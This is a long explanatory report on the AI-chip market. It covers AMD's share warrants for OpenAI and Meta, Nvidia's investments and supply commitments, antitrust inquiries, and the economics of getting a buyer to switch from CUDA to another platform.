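Agents also worsen AMD's shortage of test machines, because an engineer who used to need a couple of servers can now run dozens of agents that all need GPUs. Testing a single kernel takes only one chip, but each full test of a model with its experts spread over 64 chips takes all 64. The 6,000 GPUs AMD planned to add in late 2026 could therefore run fewer than 100 such tests at once. Simulators could replace some of these tests, but they might miss faults that appear only on real machines.

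Distributed serving is the strongest reason to doubt that CUDA's advantage is obsolete. Writing kernels suits AI agents because they can check each kernel against a reference answer and a time to beat. AMD's worst recent faults came from combinations of features across several machines, where tests take longer and the cause may be in any of several programs. Much of AMD's work on moving data between chips also depends on five or six engineers. Agents could multiply what those engineers produce, but so far the published gains are mostly for single kernels or single servers.

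Nvidia controls some of the distributed software that chipmakers share. One example is NIXL, a data-transfer library. Nvidia merged AMD's first change to it on 4 June 2026, after almost three weeks of review. In 2025, Nvidia had refused to help AMD adapt to changes in another Nvidia communication library. But NIXL's maintainers had already accepted code for Amazon's Trainium, and they said they would do the same for AMD when SemiAnalysis asked them publicly.

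AMD has since moved the rest of its separate copy into NIXL, so it no longer has to copy every improvement into its own version. In one test, two MI355X servers exchanged data at 341 gigabits a second through AMD's own network cards. But AMD support in NIXL is off by default, and as of July NIXL had no automatic tests on AMD's GPUs, a gap similar to the one PyTorch had before 2025.

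## Share deals, reserved supply and competition law

Chipmakers also compete through financial deals and by securing supply. AMD gives its largest customers shares in return for big orders. Nvidia invests in its customers and reserves components years before it needs them. Regulators in several countries are examining whether Nvidia has used its position to shut out competitors.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

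In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covered up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, almost a tenth of the company's stock, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD gave Meta a warrant on nearly the same terms in February 2026.

The customer earns the shares in stages. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI earns its first portion once AMD has delivered a gigawatt of MI450-series GPUs, and the last only when it has bought six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600, about three times the price when the companies signed. There are further technical and commercial conditions, but AMD blacked out their details and the size of each portion. OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned by 5 October 2030. Meta's deal, described in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), has the same quantities and final share-price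 target, with a deadline in February 2031.

Each customer has committed to only the first gigawatt, so 10 of the 12 gigawatts in the two deals are still optional. Purchases that other companies make on a customer's behalf can also count toward the shares it earns. OpenAI might earn shares from the Helios racks Microsoft is installing, if most of them are for OpenAI.

### A rebate of about 105%

At $600 a share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. Shan and colleagues describe this as a rebate of close to 105%, so the shares would be worth slightly more than the customer paid AMD for the hardware. Their figure implies a hardware price of about $15.2 billion per gigawatt, or $91 billion for all six. Fortune (2026) put Meta's deal at up to $100 billion, and at that price the rebate would be 96%.

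The size of the rebate depends on AMD's share price:

rebate = (160 million × share price) / price of the hardware

A customer that has bought all six gigawatts earns every share once the share price has reached $600, but how much it receives for them depends on the price when it sells.

| AMD share price at sale | Value of 160 million shares | Value per gigawatt | Rebate on $91 billion of hardware |
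|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32 billion | $5.3 billion | 35% |
| $400 | $64 billion | $10.7 billion | 70% |
| $600 | $96 billion | $16 billion | 105% |

If the price never reaches $600, the customer loses the last portion however many chips it buys.

The warrant was worth much less than $96 billion when OpenAI signed. AMD pays no dividend, so a promise of a share in 2030 cannot be worth more than a share today, which an investor could buy and keep. With AMD's shares at about $200, the warrant was worth at most $32 billion, and its conditions reduced that further. A discount of up to 35% is still very large, but it would reach 105% only if AMD's share price did much better than is likely.

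AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the warrants. AMD receives the full price of the chips in cash, but the two warrants could add 320 million shares to the roughly 1.6 billion existing ones. If AMD became worth $1.15 trillion, each share would be worth $600 with the new shares and $720 without them. Shareholders would still have tripled their money, so the deals are good for them if the orders cause much of that rise, but poor if OpenAI and Meta would have bought the chips anyway. Investors seemed to think the orders were worth the dilution, as Fortune reported that AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement.

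The customer takes a risk too, because it must pay for the chips first and gets money back only by selling its shares to other investors. Paying first is harder for OpenAI, which depends on outside funding, than for Meta, which has a very profitable advertising business.

ABI Research sees the warrants partly as a way for AMD to get advice on its software and future chips from leading developers, who gain more influence over AMD's plans in return. The OpenAI warrant, however, describes the shares as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement, and the two companies treat them as a sales discount for tax purposes.

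Most of the cost of switching to AMD comes at the start, when a customer's engineers adapt their code and find faults in AMD's software. If OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares covers that cost, AMD's other customers benefit from the repairs, and OpenAI may keep buying after 2030 without another warrant. If AMD has to offer similar terms for the next six gigawatts, the warrant will have increased sales without securing lasting adoption. AMD makes no such offer to smaller customers, and a start-up would find the method hard to copy because shares in a private company are difficult to sell.

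### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia pays cash for stakes in its customers, while AMD gives customers a stake in itself. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never completed that plan, and in February 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion instead. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips. AMD has since used the same method with Anthropic.

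Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies that rent out its GPUs. In 2025, for example, it promised to pay for any capacity that one of them, CoreWeave, could not sell, in a contract with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Such a promise makes it easier for a cloud company to borrow money for more Nvidia chips.

Critics call this circular financing. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets the money back as revenue and, at a gross margin of 75%, reports $7.5 billion of gross profit. It has spent only the $2.5 billion that the chips cost to make, and it owns a stake nominally worth $10 billion. Nvidia will have bought that stake very cheaply if the laboratory prospers, but if it fails, Nvidia will in effect have given the chips away after reporting a profit on them. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent made similar loans to their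 customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of those customers went bankrupt.

Nvidia responded to such criticism in late 2025 by telling analysts that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed raised most of their money and earned most of their income from others. The first point is largely true of the stakes. Even the $30 billion for OpenAI was only about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for the three months to October 2026, so Nvidia's own money can account for only a small part of its sales.

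Nvidia's promises to customers are larger. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion by November 2026. If the $390 billion in the headline is for supply alone, Nvidia has promised customers about $150 billion, more than a quarter's revenue. Nvidia pays for much of this kind of support only if other demand falls short, so the promises do not prove that demand is artificial, but they do mean that a downturn would hurt Nvidia more than its sales figures suggest.

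Nvidia's investments matter to competitors mainly if they keep customers from buying other chips. They have not done so at the largest laboratories, since OpenAI and Anthropic both took Nvidia's money and then ordered from AMD, Google and Amazon. A small cloud company has less bargaining power, and if its lenders rely on Nvidia's support, it may not want to risk its relationship with Nvidia by installing AMD's chips. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia could face a competition lawsuit over its financing for these smaller companies.

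### Why components are booked years ahead

An accelerator needs three things that only a few factories can make: processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the leading accelerators. A new factory for these chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes several years to build and equip, and each wafer then takes months to process. To avoid building a factory that might stand empty, TSMC asks large customers for forecasts and sometimes for money in advance.

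High-bandwidth memory, which has three main makers, consists of stacks of chips connected by thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks of 12 chips each, or 144 memory chips per GPU. An accelerator designer cannot quickly switch suppliers when memory runs short, because it has to test each supplier's memory with its own chip, which can take months. SK Hynix, one of the three makers, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026.

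Advanced packaging joins processors and memory on a shared base with far finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC is also the main supplier of this packaging, and it makes the bases on wafers. Shan and colleagues note that the MI455X has the largest base of this type now shipping, at 5.5 times the area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. A standard wafer fits fewer than 15 bases of that size, so large accelerators use up packaging capacity quickly.

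The scarcest component limits output. Suppose a company has reserved enough wafers for a million GPUs, enough packaging for 800,000, and 6 million stacks of memory. At 12 stacks per GPU, as in AMD's MI455X, it can build only 500,000. At 8 stacks, as in Nvidia's Rubin, it could build 750,000. AMD's advantage in memory capacity therefore makes it more dependent on memory suppliers. Shan and colleagues believe tight supply is why AMD dropped a second tier of cheaper memory, up to a terabyte per GPU, from its plans for the MI455X.

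AMD avoids some direct competition with Nvidia for wafers because the MI455X's computing silicon uses TSMC's newest process, while Rubin and other competing accelerators use the previous one. But both companies need TSMC's packaging, and in 2026 they were the only two shipping accelerators with the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

### Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. The products it sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to make, based on its gross margin of 74.8%. If the commitments are mostly for components, they would last more than three years at that rate, or about a year and a half if sales keep growing by 20% a quarter, as they did in the latest one.

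No competitor in merchant chips can make commitments this large. Nvidia's are more than four times the total revenue AMD would have in 2027 if it grew by 80%. Memory makers therefore have good reason to supply Nvidia first and design for its specifications. A company with an excellent new chip may then have to wait, pay more or accept slower memory. Its customers will also hesitate to rewrite their software for a chip they may be able to buy only in small numbers.

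Nvidia's orders take capacity away from other companies, but they also give suppliers the confidence to build more factories, some of whose output may go to those companies. TSMC and the memory makers want several large customers, because a single dominant one could push down their prices. AMD says it has secured what it needs to expand, and Google has reportedly turned to Intel for packaging. Reserved supply is therefore a bigger obstacle for a start-up than for AMD or Google. Cerebras and Groq largely avoided it because their chips do not use high-bandwidth memory.

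The commitments are dangerous for Nvidia if demand falls, because it may have to pay for components it cannot use. It has already taken a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for unsold stock and components it had agreed to buy, after the US began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia could easily absorb another loss of that size, as it earned a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026. But if a third of the $390 billion in commitments became useless, the loss would equal about two quarters' profit. Nvidia could not just store the chips until demand recovered, because they lose value quickly once a successor is on sale.

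These risks would probably occur together. If leading AI companies ran short of money, they would order fewer chips and Nvidia's stakes in them would lose value. The cloud companies Nvidia supports would call on its guarantees, and Nvidia would still owe its suppliers.

### The inquiries in the US, France, China and the EU

Competition law in the US and Europe allows a company to dominate a market by making better products, but limits what it may do to protect or extend that position. For example, the law restricts tying, where a company refuses to sell one product unless the customer also buys another.

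The US Department of Justice began investigating Nvidia under President Biden, and the investigation has continued under President Trump. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, officials are examining Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and its sales methods, including whether it pressured buyers. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), which also relays Reuters, reports that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

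If Nvidia did this, a customer that badly needed GPUs might buy Nvidia's network even if Broadcom's was cheaper, or Groq racks instead of a Cerebras system. Nvidia could then extend its lead in GPUs into markets where its products are easier to replace. Nvidia could argue that the parts work best together and that it sends scarce GPUs first to customers with complete systems ready to run. Investigators would need internal messages or customers' testimony to tell the two explanations apart. As 鲍 points out, the investigation is not itself evidence that Nvidia broke the law. In 2024, Nvidia gave the general answer that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

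The Justice Department is also reviewing Nvidia's acquisitions of two software companies. Run:ai's products help operators make fuller use of their AI chips, and SchedMD develops an open-source program that schedules work on many supercomputers. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open. The department is also investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal as a licence to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, September 2026). US law requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them, but a non-exclusive licence is usually exempt. Nvidia said the arrangement supports innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

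France's inquiry is probably the closest to a decision. French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during a study of cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on the company. In 2024 the French competition authority warned that the AI industry depended on CUDA. Its head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, said in July 2026 that "we are nearing the end", but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The case was still open in late October.

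China's case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which China's regulator approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy GPUs and networking together. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the US tightened its chip export controls, and announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the law, subject to further investigation. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. The timing suggests that the case is partly a response to the trade dispute with the US. A ruling would change little now that Nvidia expects no data-centre revenue from China.

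The European Commission has done less in public. In December 2024 it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions. Reuters reported that month that the Commission had also asked Nvidia's customers and competitors whether the company bundled its products, but those questions did not amount to a formal case.

### The Hugging Face purchase

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stan reports that US officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors.

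Hugging Face matters to other chipmakers because it also develops software that many people use to load and run models, including tools for chips from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. All four companies invested in it in 2023. The team behind llama.cpp, which supports many makers' hardware, joined Hugging Face in early 2026. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could release the Nvidia version of each tool first, make it the default and let the other versions fall behind, which would favour its own chips without banning anyone else's. It could also learn early which models and chips developers were starting to use.

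Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and says Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). If Nvidia broke that promise, developers could move to another site, because model files are easy to copy. That risk is a fairly strong safeguard against openly blocking competitors, but a weak one against slow maintenance of their tools, which developers might blame on the competitors.

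### Which remedies could help a competitor

A fine alone would change little, because French law caps fines at 10% of a company's worldwide annual sales. For Nvidia, that would probably be less than one recent quarter's profit.

If regulators proved that Nvidia ties GPU supplies to other purchases, an order to stop could help much more. Makers of networking equipment and specialised decode chips would gain first. A ban on giving fewer chips to customers who also buy from competitors would do more for AMD, because a company could then test a few AMD racks without fear of losing its place in Nvidia's queue. Either order would matter most while Nvidia's chips are scarce, but would be hard to enforce because Nvidia could usually find another reason for sending chips elsewhere.

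Regulators could also block the Hugging Face purchase, or approve it on condition that Nvidia gives other chipmakers equal access and keeps supporting their tools. Either decision would prevent a new obstacle for Nvidia's rivals without removing existing ones. If the French authority acts on its concern about CUDA, it could make Nvidia drop the licence clause against translating compiled code. That would reduce the legal risk for tools like ZLUDA but would not make translated kernels faster. Regulators' reported questions cover how Nvidia sells its chips and which companies it buys, not how it reserves components, so action on them is unlikely to shorten anyone's wait for memory.

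Competition law is also slow, as AMD found in its dispute with Intel. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for rebates it had given computer makers between 2002 and 2007 on condition that they bought nearly all their processors from Intel. European courts later rejected the Commission's case on the rebates, but Intel did not win the final appeal on that point until 2024, long after AMD had recovered with its Zen processors.

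The Intel case also helps explain why AMD can offer OpenAI and Meta such generous terms. A company with a small market share can usually reward large orders without much legal risk. If Nvidia offered its customers a 105% rebate for buying six gigawatts, regulators would probably ask whether it was trying to shut AMD out of the market.

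## What a new chip must offer to win customers

AMD had to offer its own shares to OpenAI and Meta, as well as chips, because a lower price is often not enough to move a customer with years of CUDA code. Economists have studied such markets since the 1980s, usually using telephones, video recorders and computers as examples. Their theories help explain why the first customers are the hardest to win. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large a discount a buyer needs and whether a new supplier can afford it.

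### Expectations that come true

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled companies whose products have network effects, such as computers, which attract more software as more people buy them. Buyers choose before they know how many others will make the same choice, so they have to rely on expectations. The price a company can charge, above its production cost, is

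price = A + v(expected users) − total sales

Here A is the most any buyer would pay for a product nobody else used, and v is the value that the product's expected users add. The price falls as total sales by all companies rise because each additional buyer is willing to pay less than the last.

Suppose that A is 10, that 7 expected users add 11 to a product's value, and that 12 add 14. If buyers expect two companies to share the market equally, each sells 7 units at a price of 10 + 11 − 14 = 7. If buyers expect only the first company to survive, it sells 12 units at a price of 10 + 14 − 12 = 12. The second company could charge only 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, which is less than its production cost, so it sells nothing. The products and buyers are the same in both cases, and the buyers' expectations turn out to be right both times.

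Intel's Gaudi accelerators had this problem. A company that expected Intel to drop Gaudi had good reason not to buy it, and weak sales made that more likely. But a few companies buy most AI chips, so one large order can change what everybody else expects. The model leaves this out because it treats every buyer as small.

Katz and Shapiro also found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while companies with small ones tend to favour it. AMD and Nvidia have behaved as the model predicts. AMD adopted open standards and then imitated CUDA with HIP, while Nvidia's licence restricts translating compiled CUDA programs.

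### Lock-in and the case against it

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed how small accidents can permanently decide which technology wins a market. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each person who adopts a technology makes it more valuable to the next.

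Suppose each person's natural preference for A or B is worth 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everybody follows their own taste, and the lead moves back and forth as in a series of coin tosses. Once A is ahead by 11, even people who prefer B choose A, and nobody chooses B again. With these numbers, one technology locks in after about 120 adopters on average, and which one it is depends on who happened to arrive first.

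A small subsidy can't overcome this lead. If A is ahead by 50, someone who naturally prefers B needs a payment of more than 40 to choose B, and someone who naturally prefers A needs more than 60. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the work, concludes that the winner is not necessarily the better technology.

In Arthur's 1983 model, no technology has an owner who could cut prices to attract early users, and each person chooses only once. The model therefore fits the researchers who took up GPU tools around 2010 better than it fits companies that now buy chips every year. Nvidia's early lead came from its own decisions as well as lucky timing. It put CUDA on every gaming card and kept it stable, while AMD repeatedly changed its tools.

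Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that lasting lock-in to a worse product is rare. They use the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats to distinguish three situations. If the formats were equally good, the winner depended on history, but no harm was done. If Beta later turned out better in ways nobody could have known, buyers may regret choosing VHS, but they did not make an avoidable mistake. The market failed only if people could have known that Beta was better and had a practical way to adopt it together, but still chose VHS. They think this last situation is unusual, because anyone who can organise a move to a better product stands to profit from it. They also deny that Beta was better.

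Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls their broader doubts about the importance of network effects "probably a minority" view. He also points out that early typists had no reason to wait for a keyboard better than QWERTY, so the market never really tested whether waiting was worthwhile.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection seems largely right about CUDA. In 2012 no other system was clearly better for training neural networks, so researchers who chose CUDA did not make an avoidable mistake. But customers can be locked in to the best product and still pay too much for it. Nvidia can keep a gross margin of about 75% partly because switching to another supplier is expensive, even for customers who think Nvidia's chips are the best.

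### Where a new supplier can get in

A switching cost ties a buyer to its own earlier purchases, while a network effect ties it to other buyers' purchases. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) reviews research on both and concludes that switching costs often make a market easy to enter on a small scale but hard to enter on a large one.

Small-scale entry is easy because a company with many locked-in customers may earn more by keeping its price high than by cutting it to compete for every new customer. Suppose the established company charges 100 and an existing customer would have to spend 30 to switch. A new supplier of an equally good product can sell to first-time buyers at 99, but it has to charge less than 70 to win existing customers. If it must charge everyone the same price, it gives first-time buyers that discount too. Buyers may also avoid a supplier that must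 become large to survive, because they will need to buy from it again later.

Demand for AI chips is growing fast, but much of the new spending comes from companies that already have CUDA code. The maker of a new chip also needs large sales to pay for its software, so it cannot stay small for long. It helps that buyers can use two platforms at once, as some early telephone users did when rival networks refused to connect to each other. Farrell and Klemperer note that this weakens network effects. The largest AI laboratories already do it.

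A new chip can also enter the market by serving new uses. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of competition between computer platforms and found that young platforms first served new kinds of use and only later challenged the established ones. The personal computer, for instance, began with hobbyists and office workers, and networks of small computers later took over work from mainframes. Nvidia challenged Intel in much the same way, moving from games to scientific computing and then to neural networks.

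The new use has to suit the new chip, though, and researchers tend to develop ideas that suit the chips they already have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out in this way for decades. Engineers built special chips for them in the 1980s and 1990s, but these lacked shared software and a consumer market that could have paid for improvements.

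GPUs suit some AI model designs better than others. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip might run such a design well, but few people will work on the design until they have the chip. Graphcore had a similar difficulty, because its chip was good at irregular models while most research money went into large, regular ones that suited GPUs.

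Hooker cites an estimate that specialised hardware pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Matrix multiplication is therefore the safest operation to design for, but it is also what Nvidia's chips do best.

### The buyer's calculation

A company thinking of leaving Nvidia can compare the saving with the cost of the move. Let S be the company's yearly spending on Nvidia's platform, including power, buildings and upkeep. Let p be the new platform's total cost per unit of peak speed, relative to Nvidia's. Let u be the fraction of its peak speed that the new platform delivers in practice, divided by the same fraction for Nvidia. The same work then costs p/u times as much as before. The company also pays F to port its software and m a year to maintain the ported version. Over T years, moving pays if

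S × T × (1 − p/u) > F + m × T

For example, suppose p is 0.70 and u is 0.85. The same work then costs nearly 18% less on the new platform. Suppose also that porting costs $50 million and upkeep costs $30 million a year, enough for 100 engineers at $300,000 each. Over three years the software work comes to $140 million, so moving saves money only if the company spends more than about $265 million a year on Nvidia's platform. At $3 an hour per GPU, that would rent about 10,000 GPUs year-round.

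The table shows how this threshold changes with p and u, to the nearest $5 million.

| Relative share of peak delivered (u) | Threshold if p = 0.70 | Threshold if p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $155 million | $95 million |
| 0.85 | $265 million | $115 million |
| 0.75 | $700 million | $140 million |
| 0.70 | No saving | $165 million |
| 0.60 | No saving | $280 million |

At p = 0.70, the saving disappears once u falls to 0.70, and then the move would not pay even if porting were free. Real chips have done worse than that. In SemiAnalysis's matrix tests of 2024, u was about 0.65 for AMD's MI300X compared with Nvidia's H100. In the worst training tests with AMD's public software, it was about 0.3. (For decode, the comparison should use memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, and there the MI300X did better.)

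A discount on the chip reduces the buyer's total cost by a smaller percentage, because the buyer still pays for power and buildings. Suppose hardware makes up 70% of the total cost on Nvidia's platform and the other costs stay the same. To cut the total cost by 30%, a new supplier has to charge 43% less than Nvidia for the same peak speed. Intel priced Gaudi 3 at about two thirds of the price of a comparable platform, which on these assumptions brings the total cost to 77% of that platform's. Customers would have saved money only if the share of peak speed that Gaudi 3 delivered in practice was more than 77% of the comparable platform's share.

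Upkeep matters more than the initial port. Halving the porting cost F alone lowers the threshold by less than a fifth, while halving both F and the upkeep cost m, as AI agents might, halves the threshold. Upkeep is expensive because new ideas are usually implemented in CUDA first and must then be ported. Patel and colleagues put the number of CUDA developers outside Nvidia at 4 million in April 2025. The selective state-space model, an alternative to the attention used in most language models, was released only in a CUDA version, and AMD's engineers had to port it. AMD needed several quarters to produce an optimised version of FlashAttention.

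Large buyers publish little about what porting costs them, so F and m are the least certain of these values. Anthropic's weekend with AMD's chips suggests that F can be far below $50 million for a company whose inference software already runs on several platforms. Yu worked alone on the patches for Huawei's chips, but redoing them for each software version counts as upkeep.

Small companies can also gain if they run only standard models. If porting costs $500,000 and upkeep costs $300,000 a year, the threshold falls to about $2.6 million a year, or roughly 100 rented GPUs. Companies that write their own kernels cannot keep porting and upkeep costs that low.

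The value of u also depends on what other customers do. Suppose u is 0.70 for a buyer who moves alone, but would rise to 0.85 if ten large buyers moved and their engineers fixed the platform's faults. All ten would save money if they moved together, but none gains by moving first. This is a form of Katz and Shapiro's problem of expectations. A supplier can get around it by paying the first customers to move, as AMD's warrants do, or by finding one customer large enough to fix the faults alone, as Amazon did with Anthropic.

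### Shortage, bargaining and risk

The formula assumes that the buyer can get as many Nvidia chips as it wants. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will last at least until the end of 2027. During a shortage, a buyer that turns down AMD's chips may get none. Suppose a company is paid $1.50 for work that costs $1 on Nvidia's platform and $1.10 on AMD's. If Nvidia has no chips left to sell, the company still makes a profit of 40 cents by using AMD's. Strong sales during a shortage are therefore weak evidence that a chip would save buyers money when supply is normal.

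A second platform also helps a buyer bargain. If a working port to AMD's chips led Nvidia to cut a customer's total costs by 3%, the $140 million of software work would pay for itself for a customer spending about $1.6 billion a year, even if that customer bought few AMD chips. Only very large buyers spend that much, but they account for most of the market. Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI and other large customers were interested in AMD again in 2025, but only at very low prices.

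The risk that a switch will fail makes customers less likely to choose a new supplier. A company that spends $300 million a year would gain about $19 million over three years if everything in the first example went well. If it gave up after a year without moving any work, it would lose $80 million, which covers the $50 million port and a year's upkeep. A one-in-five chance of that loss is enough to wipe out the expected gain. Intel's cancellations and AMD's silent errors made such a failure easy to imagine. The risk matters less to a company that spends $5 billion, because its possible gain is much larger than the cost of the port.

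Rapid change in models and chips also raises the threshold. If the buyer had to repeat the port every year, T would be 1 and the threshold would rise to about $455 million. Nvidia's customers also have to adapt to new models and chips, but Nvidia's engineers and other users do more of that work for them.

### What the seller has to earn

A chipmaker recovers its development costs from its gross profit, so the sales it needs are

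sales = development cost / gross margin

If a chip generation costs $3 billion to develop, including its software and rack, the maker needs $6 billion in sales to recover that at a 50% margin, or $10 billion at a 30% margin. Nvidia's margin is about 75%, so it would need $4 billion. Its data-centre business takes in that much every three and a half days.

To reach $6 billion in sales, a supplier would need about 16 customers just above the $265 million threshold, if each bought enough hardware for three years. A single very large order would also be enough. One gigawatt of AMD's systems costs about $15 billion by Shan and colleagues' figures, and at a 50% margin that order would cover the cost of the chip generation more than twice. This is probably why new suppliers concentrate on a few huge buyers, even though they can demand the best terms.

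Published estimates of development costs are much lower than $3 billion. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. At a 50% margin, $160 million of sales would cover the top of that range. The companies' spending suggests that a whole platform costs far more. Graphcore raised about $700 million and still ran short of money, while Cerebras raised $2.85 billion in equity before going public. AMD spent $5 billion on research in 2022, although that covered all its products. The $3 billion figure is probably too high for a start-up with one chip and a few models to support, but reasonable for a company that wants to match Nvidia's libraries, network and racks.

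The maker also has little time to earn the money back. Patel and Singh note that the major suppliers now release new accelerators about once a year, so a chip that took three years to develop may be the newest on sale for only one year. If it arrives six months late, as several of Intel's and AMD's chips effectively did, it may miss half of that year, when it would sell best.

A supplier can accept low margins at first in the hope that its early customers will come back. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as investing in market share, and they cite evidence that companies short of cash do less of it. In recessions, the most financially constrained supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains. AMD was short of cash when deep learning took off, and most start-ups still are.

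### How far Nvidia could cut its prices

Nvidia could respond to a cheaper competitor by lowering its own prices. Even if it halved them, it would still have a gross margin of about 50%.

Suppose Nvidia's chip sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, and a competitor's chip matches it in peak speed and manufacturing cost. Power, buildings and other costs add 43 to either chip, so the chip is 70% of the total cost on Nvidia's platform. The competitor can reach a p of 0.70 by charging 57, which gives it a margin of 56%, close to AMD's actual margin. If Nvidia then halves its price, its customers pay 93 in total. With u at 0.85, the competitor would have to cut its price to about 36 to match that, even without counting the customer's porting costs. Its margin would fall to 31%, and it would need nearly $10 billion of sales to recover its $3 billion.

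Halving data-centre prices for everybody would cost Nvidia about $54 billion a quarter, most of its current profit. It could keep individual customers for much less. A customer that spends $1 billion a year would gain from moving to the competitor in the first example, but Nvidia could remove that gain by cutting its hardware price by about 19%, and its margin on that customer would still be 69%.

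If Nvidia had to give every customer the same 19% price cut, it would lose about $20 billion of gross profit per quarter. It earns that much on roughly 25% of its data-centre sales, so in the short run it would do better to keep its price and lose up to that share of sales to competitors. Farrell and Klemperer describe this opening for small-scale entry.

The opening is smaller in AI chips for two reasons. Nvidia negotiates with its largest customers individually, so it can limit discounts to those it might really lose, though competition law may restrict discounts conditional on not buying from rivals. Each customer that leaves also helps to fix a competitor's software, which makes it easier for that competitor to win the next one. Nvidia might therefore cut its prices well before competitors have taken a quarter of its sales.

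Nvidia has not needed to cut its prices yet, although sales of AMD's chips and Google's TPUs are growing quickly. While demand exceeds supply, lower prices would bring Nvidia few extra sales. Its competitors' recent orders are therefore poor evidence of how well they would compete if Nvidia halved its prices.
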